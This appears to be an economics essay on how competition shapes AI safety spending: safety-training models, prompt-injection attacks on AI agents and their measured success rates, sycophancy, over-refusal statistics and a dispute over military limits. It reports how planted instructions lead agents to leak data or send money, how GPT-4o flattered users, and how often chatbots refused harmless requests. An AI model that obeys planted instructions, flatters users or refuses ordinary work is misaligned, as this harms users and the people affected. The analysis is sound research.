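The number is smaller because part of a client's gain from fewer accidents comes from its rivals. A client with lower costs sells more, which pushes down prices and leads the others to sell less. Suppose two clients sell very similar products (γ = 0.9), and M and the margin 1 − a − w both equal 1. When one client cuts its unit cost by a small amount, its profit rises by 0.43 times that amount and its rival's falls by 0.19 times, so the industry gains only 0.24. The client weighs the full 0.43, about 1.8 times the weight that would be best for the industry. With five clients, the one that cuts its cost gains 0.27 and the other four lose a total of 0.21. The industry gains 0.06, and the ratio of the client's gain to the industry's rises to 4.3.

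In this sense, Tsoy concludes, competition generally leads clients to invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit. They do not necessarily invest more as competition grows. The table continues the example. Its last column assumes β = 1, which makes the amount of training proportional to the square root of A.

| Clients (m) | Sales per client (q*) | Client's sensitivity (A) | Industry-optimal value (A_ind) | Ratio | Safety data per client (two clients = 100) |
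|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 92 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 4.3 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 8.4 | 62 |

As the number of clients rises from two to five, the ratio more than doubles, but A falls from 0.43 to 0.27 and each client uses about a fifth less safety data. With more rivals to take business from, a client gains more from a cost advantage on each unit it sells, which alone would raise A by about 22%. But A falls overall because each client's sales drop by almost half, leaving fewer units on which to save.

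This resembles the Schumpeterian effect, which discourages laggards in the 2005 model, but Tsoy's clients do less even though they are equals. In the 2005 model, an equal that innovates escapes competition with its rival. Tsoy assumes that accident costs are small, so a client that reduces them gains only a slight edge and still faces all its rivals.

Total spending would be a misleading measure of safety here. Five clients that each use 79 units of data use nearly twice as much in total as two clients that each use 100, yet each of the five runs a less safe system. The five are paying separately for work that overlaps.

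Competition can also be measured by how similar the clients' products are. If the products become more alike while the number of clients stays the same, A falls at first and then rises. With two clients, it drops from 0.50 for unrelated products to 0.42 when γ is about 0.67, then rises slightly to 0.44 as the products become identical. This U-shaped curve is the opposite of the inverted U in the patent studies.

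Industry profit is also a poor standard for safety because it ignores consumers. If we count what consumers gain from lower prices, the best value of A would be about 0.46 with two clients, so they would be investing slightly too little. With five clients it would be 0.21, below the actual 0.27, so they would be investing too much. In an appendix, Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers. If this harm equaled the accident costs that clients bear, and training reduced it in the same way, the best value with five clients would rise to about 0.39, and they too would be investing too little.

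### Why the provider may do too little

Safety training by the provider helps every client at once, but the provider recovers only part of its value. The provider pays for the training before negotiating fees, so clients have no need to reimburse it. Each client bargains separately over its own benefit and keeps a share that depends on the provider's bargaining power, φ.

If clients are doing some training of their own, the provider's best choice with a subscription fee is

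n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where λ_p is what an example costs the provider. Coordinated firms would use the same formula without φ. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. A fee per token makes this worse. It raises the client's cost of each sale and so reduces its sales, which limits how much the provider can charge. With two clients and γ = 0.9, the provider then collects only about 16% of the best amount. The clients would be better off as a group if they paid for more, but no single client has a reason to.

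Clients that do their own training make up for the provider's shortfall and reach the same total, k_m, so the shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the final systems less safe. When the provider has done enough that clients add nothing, its choice alone determines how safe the systems are. Safety can then exceed the industry's best level if clients compete hard and the provider has enough bargaining power. Small businesses that buy a ready-made chatbot probably fit this case.

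More competition among clients then increases safety, because total sales rise from 0.69 to 0.89 as the number of clients goes from two to five, and the provider spreads its training cost over more use of its AI. So even within this one economic model, the effect of competition depends on who does the safety work.

Fines for accidents increase b, and so increase training, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Moving part of the clients' existing liability to the provider only raises the fee to cover it. A minimum safety standard has no effect if clients already meet it. A higher standard increases training, but a very strict one can make clients give up the AI model or drive the provider out of the market.

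### Competition between developers

The competition discussed so far is among businesses that buy AI, such as travel agencies, whereas escape competition concerns the developers who supply them. Tsoy considers the case of several providers in an appendix and finds that they would charge lower fees but do the same amount of safety training. A second provider gives each client a better alternative if negotiations fail, so the client can negotiate a lower fee. It does not change the value of an additional training example, so neither the provider nor the client changes how much it invests.

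This result follows from the way the appendix sets up competition. Providers and clients are paired, for example at random, before any provider chooses its level of safety. A provider therefore can't win clients by making its model more reliable, which rules out the main reward of escape competition. The setup also needs some cost of switching providers, because without one the providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing from their clients and left the market.

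The spending data suggest that real developers can win business this way, at least in part. Their customers often pay several suppliers and can shift work between them, and Anthropic gained a lot of market share while few teams dropped a supplier. In the bank example, a developer that prevents $400,000 of losses wins the client and keeps up to $400,000 a year until a rival matches the improvement. Whether the research pays for itself depends largely on how quickly rivals catch up, which neither the surveys nor the spending data measure.

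In Tsoy's model, a client that uses an open AI model gets only the safety built into it and whatever the client adds, because no provider is paid to improve it. A client whose provider had been doing all the safety training is generally less safe after switching. In Morning Consult's survey, 45% of managers at the largest companies said they were likely to move more of their AI use to open-source or self-hosted models within a year. If the surveys about their priorities are right, few of them would be doing so for reliability. Cheaper models also put downward pressure on the fees that pay for a provider's safety training.

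Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers frequent, smaller errors that decline predictably with more training data. Its cost formula still implies that clients would fund protection against wider harms only to the extent that those harms cost them money. Tsoy counts refusing to help with misconduct among the behaviors that training can improve, but if strangers bear the entire cost of the misconduct, b is zero. Then k_m is also zero, and the client pays for no safety training, however many rivals it has.

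## Protecting AI agents from hidden instructions

AI agents carry out tasks such as sorting email or writing software with little supervision. They read web pages, messages and files from strangers, who can plant instructions in them. An agent that mistakes these instructions for its user's wishes might forward private messages, delete files or send money. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike a customer-service chatbot's made-up answer, this kind of failure is deliberately caused by an attacker. The attacker does not need to choose a victim, because one planted message can affect every agent that reads it.

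Much of the loss from hidden instructions falls on the customer, for example when its agent pays a false invoice. Some falls on others, such as clients whose records the agent gives away. Customers therefore have a selfish reason to pay for protection, but for less protection than everyone affected would want.

### Defenses and published results

One defense is to train the model to ignore planted instructions and continue its task. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI reported that in a test on an older model, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Other defenses operate outside the model. One filter checks incoming material for suspected planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, so an attacker has to get past both. The product can also ask the user to approve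 payments and messages, and the customer can limit what the agent may read and do.

The filters can matter more than the model in stopping these attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, includes a test of agents that browse the web. Attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts on the model alone and in none with Anthropic's filters on. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, the filters cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%.

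Anthropic runs most of its tests itself, but both it and OpenAI also report results from Gray Swan, an outside company. Gray Swan's test is based on a public competition in which people tried to attack leading models, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The paper's coauthors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and of the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, so competing developers helped build a test that now ranks them. Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models and tries them on new ones. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over many scenarios. The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which were published two days apart and report tests with almost the same set of attacks.

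| Model | Developer | July 2026 test | September 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |

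Figures in different columns are not comparable. The rate for Claude Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September because the test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Within each column, newer models generally did better than the ones they replaced. The attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra was less than a third of the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had barely improved on GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, which counts single attempts, the rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

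The comparison between companies is rougher because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's prompt injection filters, but tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on. Other companies' models may or may not have had such protection.

A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. In a coding test, an automated attacker that had practiced on earlier Claude models succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.7% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes researchers who found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar setbacks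 in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

Results also depend on the kind of work. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through the screen, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The July results were also uneven. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had been equally difficult, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time, but the actual figure was 20%. Some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others, and a buyer's risk depends on which of them resemble its own use.

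### Whether security wins customers

Better resistance could be worth a lot to a buyer. In the July test, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Suppose a company's agent meets 100 equally good attacks a year and each success costs $10,000. The company would expect to lose $31,000 a year with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2,000 with Opus 5, so it should be willing to pay up to $29,000 more for Opus 5 if the two are otherwise equal. If half of each loss falls on outsiders who can't recover it, that maximum would fall to $14,500. Real buyers don't know how many attacks to expect, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that success rates in a developer's tests are not the probability of a breach in practice.

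Anthropic presents the results as a contest. In July it pointed out that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Six weeks later OpenAI published a much improved result from Gray Swan's test. In February, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had disclosed less detail than Anthropic. Competition may have encouraged disclosure, because once one developer publishes good figures, buyers may assume the worst about a rival that publishes none.

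It is harder to say whether competition also encouraged the research. OpenAI had probably begun its work on Astra's defenses before Anthropic's July comparison. Developers run agents on their own confidential code, so they need protection whether or not customers pay for it. Government institutes also helped build the test. A decline in successful attacks does not show how much any company spent, or whether it would have spent less with fewer rivals.

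Evidence that security wins customers would have to separate its effect from that of ability. Fable 5.1 makes a possible comparison because it is more capable than Opus 5 but did worse in the coding test with the automated attacker. If companies that let agents read outside code stayed with Opus 5 while others upgraded, security would be a likely reason. Other good evidence would be lost business after a publicized attack, or purchasing contracts that set a maximum attack success rate. VentureBeat argues that buyers can use the published rates this way, but its advice doesn't show what buyers actually do. The security reasons that managers gave Morning Consult for changing their AI setup cover much more than prompt injection. Anthropic's announcement of its next model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), put performance, coding and science ahead of safety, which suggests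 that the company expected ability to attract more buyers.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

A company may never notice that an agent has leaked a file, and a year without a known attack may mean only that nobody tried. Buyers therefore can't easily judge security before they buy, or even for some time afterward. A developer could charge for a secure product, neglect the security work and profit from the savings until customers found out.

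Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a seller will resist this temptation. The price has to exceed cost by enough that the future profits a cheating seller would lose are worth more than what it gains by cheating. In a simple version of the argument, a developer earns a profit of m per customer each year if it does its security work properly. Neglecting the work saves s a year. Customers find out after T years and all leave for good. If r is the annual interest rate, the savings have grown to s[(1 + r)^T − 1](1 + r)/r by the time customers find out. The profits lost from then on are worth m(1 + r)/r. The developer keeps up its security if the lost profits are at least as large, which means that

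m ≥ s[(1 + r)^T − 1].

If security costs $100 a year per customer and the interest rate is 10%, the developer needs a profit of at least $10 to have a good reason to do the work when customers would discover neglect after one year, $33 when they would discover it after three, and $159 when they would discover it after ten. If tougher competition then cuts profit from $40 to $20, a developer whose neglect would be discovered after three years no longer has a good reason to do the work.

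When buyers can't see an improvement, a firm's reward for making it is the chance to keep earning a profit from customers who trust the firm. Competition reduces that profit, which weakens the incentive to improve. In the car model, competition has the opposite effect because buyers can see the improvement and pay for it at once.

Competition does not have to eliminate this extra profit. Undercutting may not win over buyers who understand the argument, because they should distrust a seller whose price leaves too little profit to be worth protecting. Klein and Leffler expected rivals to compete for these profits in other ways, such as spending on advertising and other assets that lose their value if customers leave. Heavy advertising is then some evidence of good quality, because a firm that planned to cheat would waste the money. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns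 to Reputations*, showed that the higher price also repays a firm for building its reputation, since a newcomer has to supply good quality before buyers expect it. But buyers can recognize a suspiciously low price only if they know roughly what good quality costs, which is difficult in AI because costs fall so fast that a cheap service may be efficient rather than careless.

Competition also gives disappointed customers somewhere to go. Suppose half the customers have no real alternative and stay after the developer's neglect becomes known, and the developer then has to restore their security. It loses only half as much future profit, so with a one-year delay it must earn $20 per customer, instead of $10, to have a reason to do the work. Many companies already pay two AI suppliers, which makes leaving easier. A developer that expects rapid growth also has a lot of future profit to protect,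 even if it earns little now. The most worrying seller is short of money and might not survive long enough for its reputation to matter.

### Reputation and liability

Courts can add to a careless seller's losses. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, modeled how liability and reputation together affect firms that sell somewhat different products, where each customer prefers the product closest to its needs. If firms had to pay for all the harm their products cause, customers would have less reason to be careful. The owner of an AI agent, for example, might let it send payments without approval. Chen and Hua found that partial liability, together with concern for reputation, can lead firms to invest in safety while leaving customers a reason to take care.

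In their model, the effect of competition depends on its source. If products become more alike, each firm gains less from keeping its reputation, and the best level of liability rises. If more firms enter the market, each sells less, so it has less to lose from a damaged reputation but also less to save by neglecting safety. The best level of liability can then rise or fall. The first result implies that if developers' AI models become more alike, the law should hold developers responsible for a larger share of the harm.

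Developers may try to avoid liability by contract. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, examined a seller whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. If the accident-prone customers still gain the most from the product after subtracting their losses, the seller disclaims liability and invests too little in safety. AI agents may well fit this case. A company that uses agents heavily meets more attacks than an occasional user, but probably also gains much more from the agents. The developer has to set a price that the occasional user will accept, and that user faces few attacks and so will pay little for protection.

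### Do rivals make software vendors fix flaws faster?

Ordinary software provides the closest real evidence, because its buyers can't see security either. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied how long vendors took to release a patch, an update that fixes a flaw. Different vendors' programs often contain the same flaw, for instance because they share code. The study measured the effect of competition by comparing flaws that affected different numbers of vendors.

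Arora and colleagues found evidence that two kinds of pressure led vendors to patch flaws faster. One came from direct rivals with the same flaw, because customers could compare how quickly each vendor fixed it. The other came from companies in other markets that had the same flaw but did not compete with the vendor for customers.

Companies in other markets also affect how quickly vendors patch, so faster patching shouldn't be credited entirely to rivalry for customers. When any vendor publishes a patch, attackers can learn about the flaw and look for it in unpatched programs, so the remaining vendors have to act quickly. A flaw that many vendors share may also attract more publicity and more help in fixing it. Patching speed measures how vendors respond to a known problem, not how much they spent on preventing it, so a firm could patch quickly and still sell badly designed software.

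*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found a different pattern among web browsers, which are free and earn money from advertising. Between 2007 and 2016, vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit shrank when a vendor became too dominant. This fits the reputation argument, since a vendor with a larger market share has more advertising income to lose.

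The two results may both be right. In the 2010 study, rivals had the same flaw at the same time, so slow vendors were easy to identify. This made a normally hidden part of quality much easier to see, which gave competition a chance to help. Gray Swan's test allows a similar comparison of AI agents by trying the same attacks on many models.

### What independent tests change

A trustworthy test lets the developer of a more secure agent charge more than its rival. In the example, the buyer would pay up to $29,000 more for Opus 5. Escape competition can then work as it does for cleaner cars.

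Tests help even when buyers won't pay extra for a better score, because they expose neglect sooner. In the earlier example, a developer needed a profit of $33 per customer to have a reason to do its security work if buyers took three years to discover neglect. If independent testers would expose it within three months, the developer needs only about $2.40, so it can still have a reason to do the work under much tougher price competition.

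Legally requiring a certificate that a product meets a minimum standard reduces how much a developer can save by being careless. If $40 of the $100 in security spending becomes compulsory, a careless developer can save only $60, and the profit needed to make full security worthwhile falls from $33 to about $20. However, Shapiro showed that the best standard will generally remove products that some buyers would have liked, such as a cheap agent for work that involves nothing private. Unlike a published score, a certificate that shows only a pass also gives developers no reward for exceeding the minimum.

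Once every model gets a nearly perfect score on a test, developers can no longer stand out by improving on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped older prompt-injection tests because recent models had reached that point. Harder tests restore the incentive to improve, and Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions to find new attacks.

Testing also requires new attacks because real attackers adapt. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a test commissioned by Anthropic found no successful attacks on its coding agent, but an independent researcher later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. A developer that pays for a test has some control over what the tester looks for, and a test reported honestly can still be too narrow to protect the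 buyer.

Outside testers have different incentives from developers. PromptArmor, a security company, ranks models in *FrontierBreach* by testing them on business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. It advertises *FrontierBreach* as the only known test in which attacks have succeeded against one version of Google's Gemini 4. A company that sells protection has as much reason to find weaknesses as a developer has to report few of them, so buyers benefit from looking at both sets of results.

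## When buyers want less safety: emissions tests, flattery and refusals

Companies that use AI agents want protection from planted instructions, even if they can't easily tell how much they are getting. But buyers would rather have less of some other kinds of safety. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user would usually have preferred an answer. This is like a negative δ in the car model, where drivers would pay less for a cleaner car. The less safe product then earns more. Competition makes this worse, because a strict firm loses more customers when they can switch to a competitor.

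### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, such as repair shops, dealers and gas stations, to carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied how competition among these businesses affects the results.

Drivers have good reasons to want a pass. After a failure, the owner has to pay for repairs, drive about 50 miles so the car's computer can rerun its checks, and come back for another test. If the car still fails after more than $450 in repairs, the owner can get a one-year exemption. When that expires, the owner has to scrap the car or sell it somewhere with looser rules. If a car passes when it should have failed, most of its pollution harms other people.

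The testing station also gains when a car passes. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract drivers with a discount, and they earn more from repairs. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed an estimated $2,200 of service and repairs a year, about half of it gross profit for the shop. Bennett and colleagues found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year. Since 42% of cars normally returned, a failure lowered that chance by nearly five percentage points. If a returning Jeep owner buys all repairs from the station, failing the Jeep has an expected loss of about $50 in gross profit in the next year alone, more than the test fee. A failure can bring in repair work immediately, but the owner can take the car elsewhere, and stations with more rivals were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

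The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the cars' make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and neighborhood. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

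Stations with many others nearby could also have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbors. To check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organizations' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

The study also compared cars that were easier and harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after a lot of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could be tested with two of these checks incomplete, but cars from 2001 onward were allowed only one, which made the trick much harder. Competition raised pass rates among the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. This small change in the test seems to have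 removed most of the harm from competition, at least for this form of cheating.

New stations, 40% of which closed within a year, responded to rivals much more strongly than established stations did. Rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners switched stations less often.

Bennett and colleagues say they can't prove that competition caused the leniency. If it did, about 39,000 passing tests over the four years would have been failures if every station had been a local monopoly. The paper equates the resulting pollution with that of a million extra cars, but this assumes that the improperly passed cars were among the dirtiest on the road.

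When computerized tests replaced tailpipe tests, some stations also found new ways to cheat, such as clearing fault codes or plugging in a clean car of the same make and model. This is also a form of escape competition, in which stations keep their customers by finding better ways to cheat.

The result fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that competition worsens conduct when prices are fixed and buyers prefer bad conduct. Many people use chatbots for free, so a developer can't offer them a lower price to make up for a refusal.

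### Flattery and what users approve of

Drivers who shop around for a lenient emissions test know what they want, and the pollution harms other people. A chatbot's flattery may harm the same users who enjoy it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's concerns included mental health, emotional dependence and risky behavior. It began to withdraw the update after three days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small change in the model's behavior could affect many people.

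In training this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the update's release, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. But OpenAI had asked them to judge tone and style, with no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The company had also run A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. Users liked the new version, which persuaded OpenAI to release it.

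An A/B test is a fairly good guide to what will attract users in the next few weeks, but it can miss later effects. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people who try an honest chatbot keep using it. A flattering one keeps 55, but its bad advice then drives away 2% of its remaining users each month. The flattering chatbot has more users for the first five months and fewer from the sixth, though its total use stays ahead until about the tenth month. A test that lasts a few weeks would therefore favor the flattering chatbot, even though it gets less total use over two years. If users never connect the bad advice with the chatbot, they don't leave, and flattery stays profitable.

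Experiments since then suggest that people often fail to make this connection. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

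Continued use is not good evidence of benefit either. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, describes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps, where users talk with an artificial friend or partner. When users said goodbye, emotionally manipulative replies kept them engaged for longer.

People may even prefer a false answer to an admission of ignorance. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still slightly happier overall with a system that never refused. A company that loses money when its chatbot invents an answer would prefer a refusal.

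Competition both encourages and discourages flattery. It makes first impressions more valuable, because a user who isn't pleased right away can try another chatbot, but it also makes it easier for users to leave when they realize they got bad advice. The April update was so flattering that people noticed and complained within days. Milder flattery is more likely to persist, because users may enjoy it without recognizing it.

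### How users rate refusals

When a chatbot refuses to help with something dangerous, it usually protects people other than the user, just as a strict emissions test protects people other than the driver. Much of the evidence on how users react comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two AI models and choose the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that chose the right category for an answer 88% of the time.

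An ethical refusal turns down a request because it is illegal, harmful or inappropriate. A technical refusal turns one down because the model can't do the task, for example when it has no access to current prices. The table lists answers that mention one of these problems but try to help anyway as qualified answers.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
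| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Qualified on ethical grounds | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Qualified on technical grounds | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after adjusting for the models involved and the length of their answers. Users may accept that a model lacks some ability but resent a judgment about their request.

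Users objected much less to caution when they still got help. Answers with ethical caveats won slightly more often than ordinary answers, partly because some were compared with refusals. Against ordinary answers alone, they won 27% of the time.

Many of the refusals were also hard to justify. About 70% of the ethical refusals responded to requests that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals won 7% of the time, while refusals of flagged requests won 11%, with rates of 15% for illegal activity and 17% for hate speech. If the models had answered every refused request and won as often as they did with ordinary answers, nearly three-quarters of the additional wins would have come from unflagged requests. Some of those requests may still have been harmful, because the tool can miss subtle cases.

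This gives developers a commercial reason to study how to refuse more precisely, including how to avoid wrongly blocking legitimate biology requests. Better wording can also help. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, probably because many gave reasons or suggested alternatives. But even a justified refusal did far worse than an ordinary answer. A developer can win more comparisons by refusing fewer harmless requests or by refusing fewer dangerous ones.

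Users' ethical judgments may not correct this. In an experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked about 480 people whether a chatbot's response was ethically appropriate. The way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments, and the user's intent for only 0.04%. This suggests that people judge a safeguard largely by how it treats the user and give little weight to what the user might do with an answer.

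Choosing between two answers on a website is different from abandoning a product. Kireyev came closer to measuring lost use by studying real conversations with 15 AI models. Users who receive refusals tend to ask for riskier things than other users, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. However, a model's answers are partly random, so it sometimes refuses a request that it grants at another time. Kireyev therefore compared what users did after near-identical requests, some refused and others granted.

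In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13B, it reduced the gap between refused and other conversations from 21 points to 3, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Across successive versions of GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17.4 points in March 2023 to 9.8 in January 2024. But another message is not always a good sign, since 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal in one group of GPT-3.5 users repeated or escalated the original request.

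These models are old, their users were often enthusiasts or testers, and leaving a conversation is not the same as canceling a subscription. The total loss may also be small for a general-purpose chatbot. If it refuses something in 3% of conversations, and each refusal makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to continue, the share of users who continue falls by only 0.3 points. An app for role-play or companionship, where people ask for risky content more often, could lose much more.

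Users who want risky content can also go to a different developer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used the same kind of paired comparisons to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Closed models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Requiring every developer to follow the same refusal policy would remove the open-source models' advantage, but according to the study it could also concentrate the market among developers of closed models.

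The person who pays for a model is not always the one who sees its refusals. An employer may want its customer-service chatbot to turn down insults, legal questions and dangerous requests, even if users would like an answer. The employer is a little like the police department that tests its own cars. Pressure to refuse less should therefore be strongest where users choose the product themselves.

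### A dispute over military limits

Companies with green products have higher sales growth, which suggests that some buyers will pay for restraint that protects others. In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department tested whether AI buyers will too.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with defense contractors. On February 27, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million,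 to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified systems.

Some consumers soon began boycotting ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). ChatGPT's American uninstalls rose 295% the day after OpenAI's announcement and its downloads fell 13%, according to the app-tracking company Sensor Tower (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*). On March 2, Americans downloaded Claude about 149,000 times and ChatGPT about 124,000 times, according to another tracker (Parallaxa, *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff*). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week.

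These figures show that a visible stand on limits can change what many people do, at least for a few days. They are much weaker evidence of how many people will pay for such limits. Downloading a free app takes little effort, and the dispute gave Claude much free publicity. Claude was also gaining before the dispute came to a head, rising from 131st in Apple's American app store on January 30 to the top 20 during February, according to Parameter. The 295% increase in uninstalls could also represent a small share of users. If 0.1% normally delete the app on a given day, the increase means that about 0.4% did.

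The new users might still have been worth a lot to Anthropic. At $20 a month, about 833,000 people subscribing for a year would bring in the full $200 million. If a million people signed up each day for a week, roughly one in eight would have to subscribe for that long. Some would have joined without the dispute, so the share would have to be higher among those it attracted.

The $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider loss of defense work could cost more. In March, Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cited the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that defense contracts were perhaps 5% of the company's business. Revenue growth in the third quarter alone was enough to replace such a loss many times over, so Anthropic could afford its stand. But the company sells mostly to businesses,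 and its growth seems to depend mainly on how good its models are, so the revenue doesn't show that customers rewarded the stand.

People may also have had reasons other than concern for strangers. Mass surveillance inside the United States could affect American users themselves, and some may have wanted to punish OpenAI or oppose the Trump administration. Better evidence would show whether people who joined Claude that week were as likely to still be paying a year later as people who joined at other times, and whether they stayed when a rival released a better model.

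The government was also a buyer that wanted fewer limits, and it has far more power to punish a supplier than an ordinary customer does. In August, a federal judge in California called one version of its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. Other developers that sell to the government now have to consider the risk of being punished this way when they set limits.

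Anthropic's limits were also unusually easy for the public to understand. They were terms in a contract, and a fight with the government put them on the front pages. A developer that spends the same money making a model harder to misuse gets no such publicity, and most of its customers will never notice the difference.

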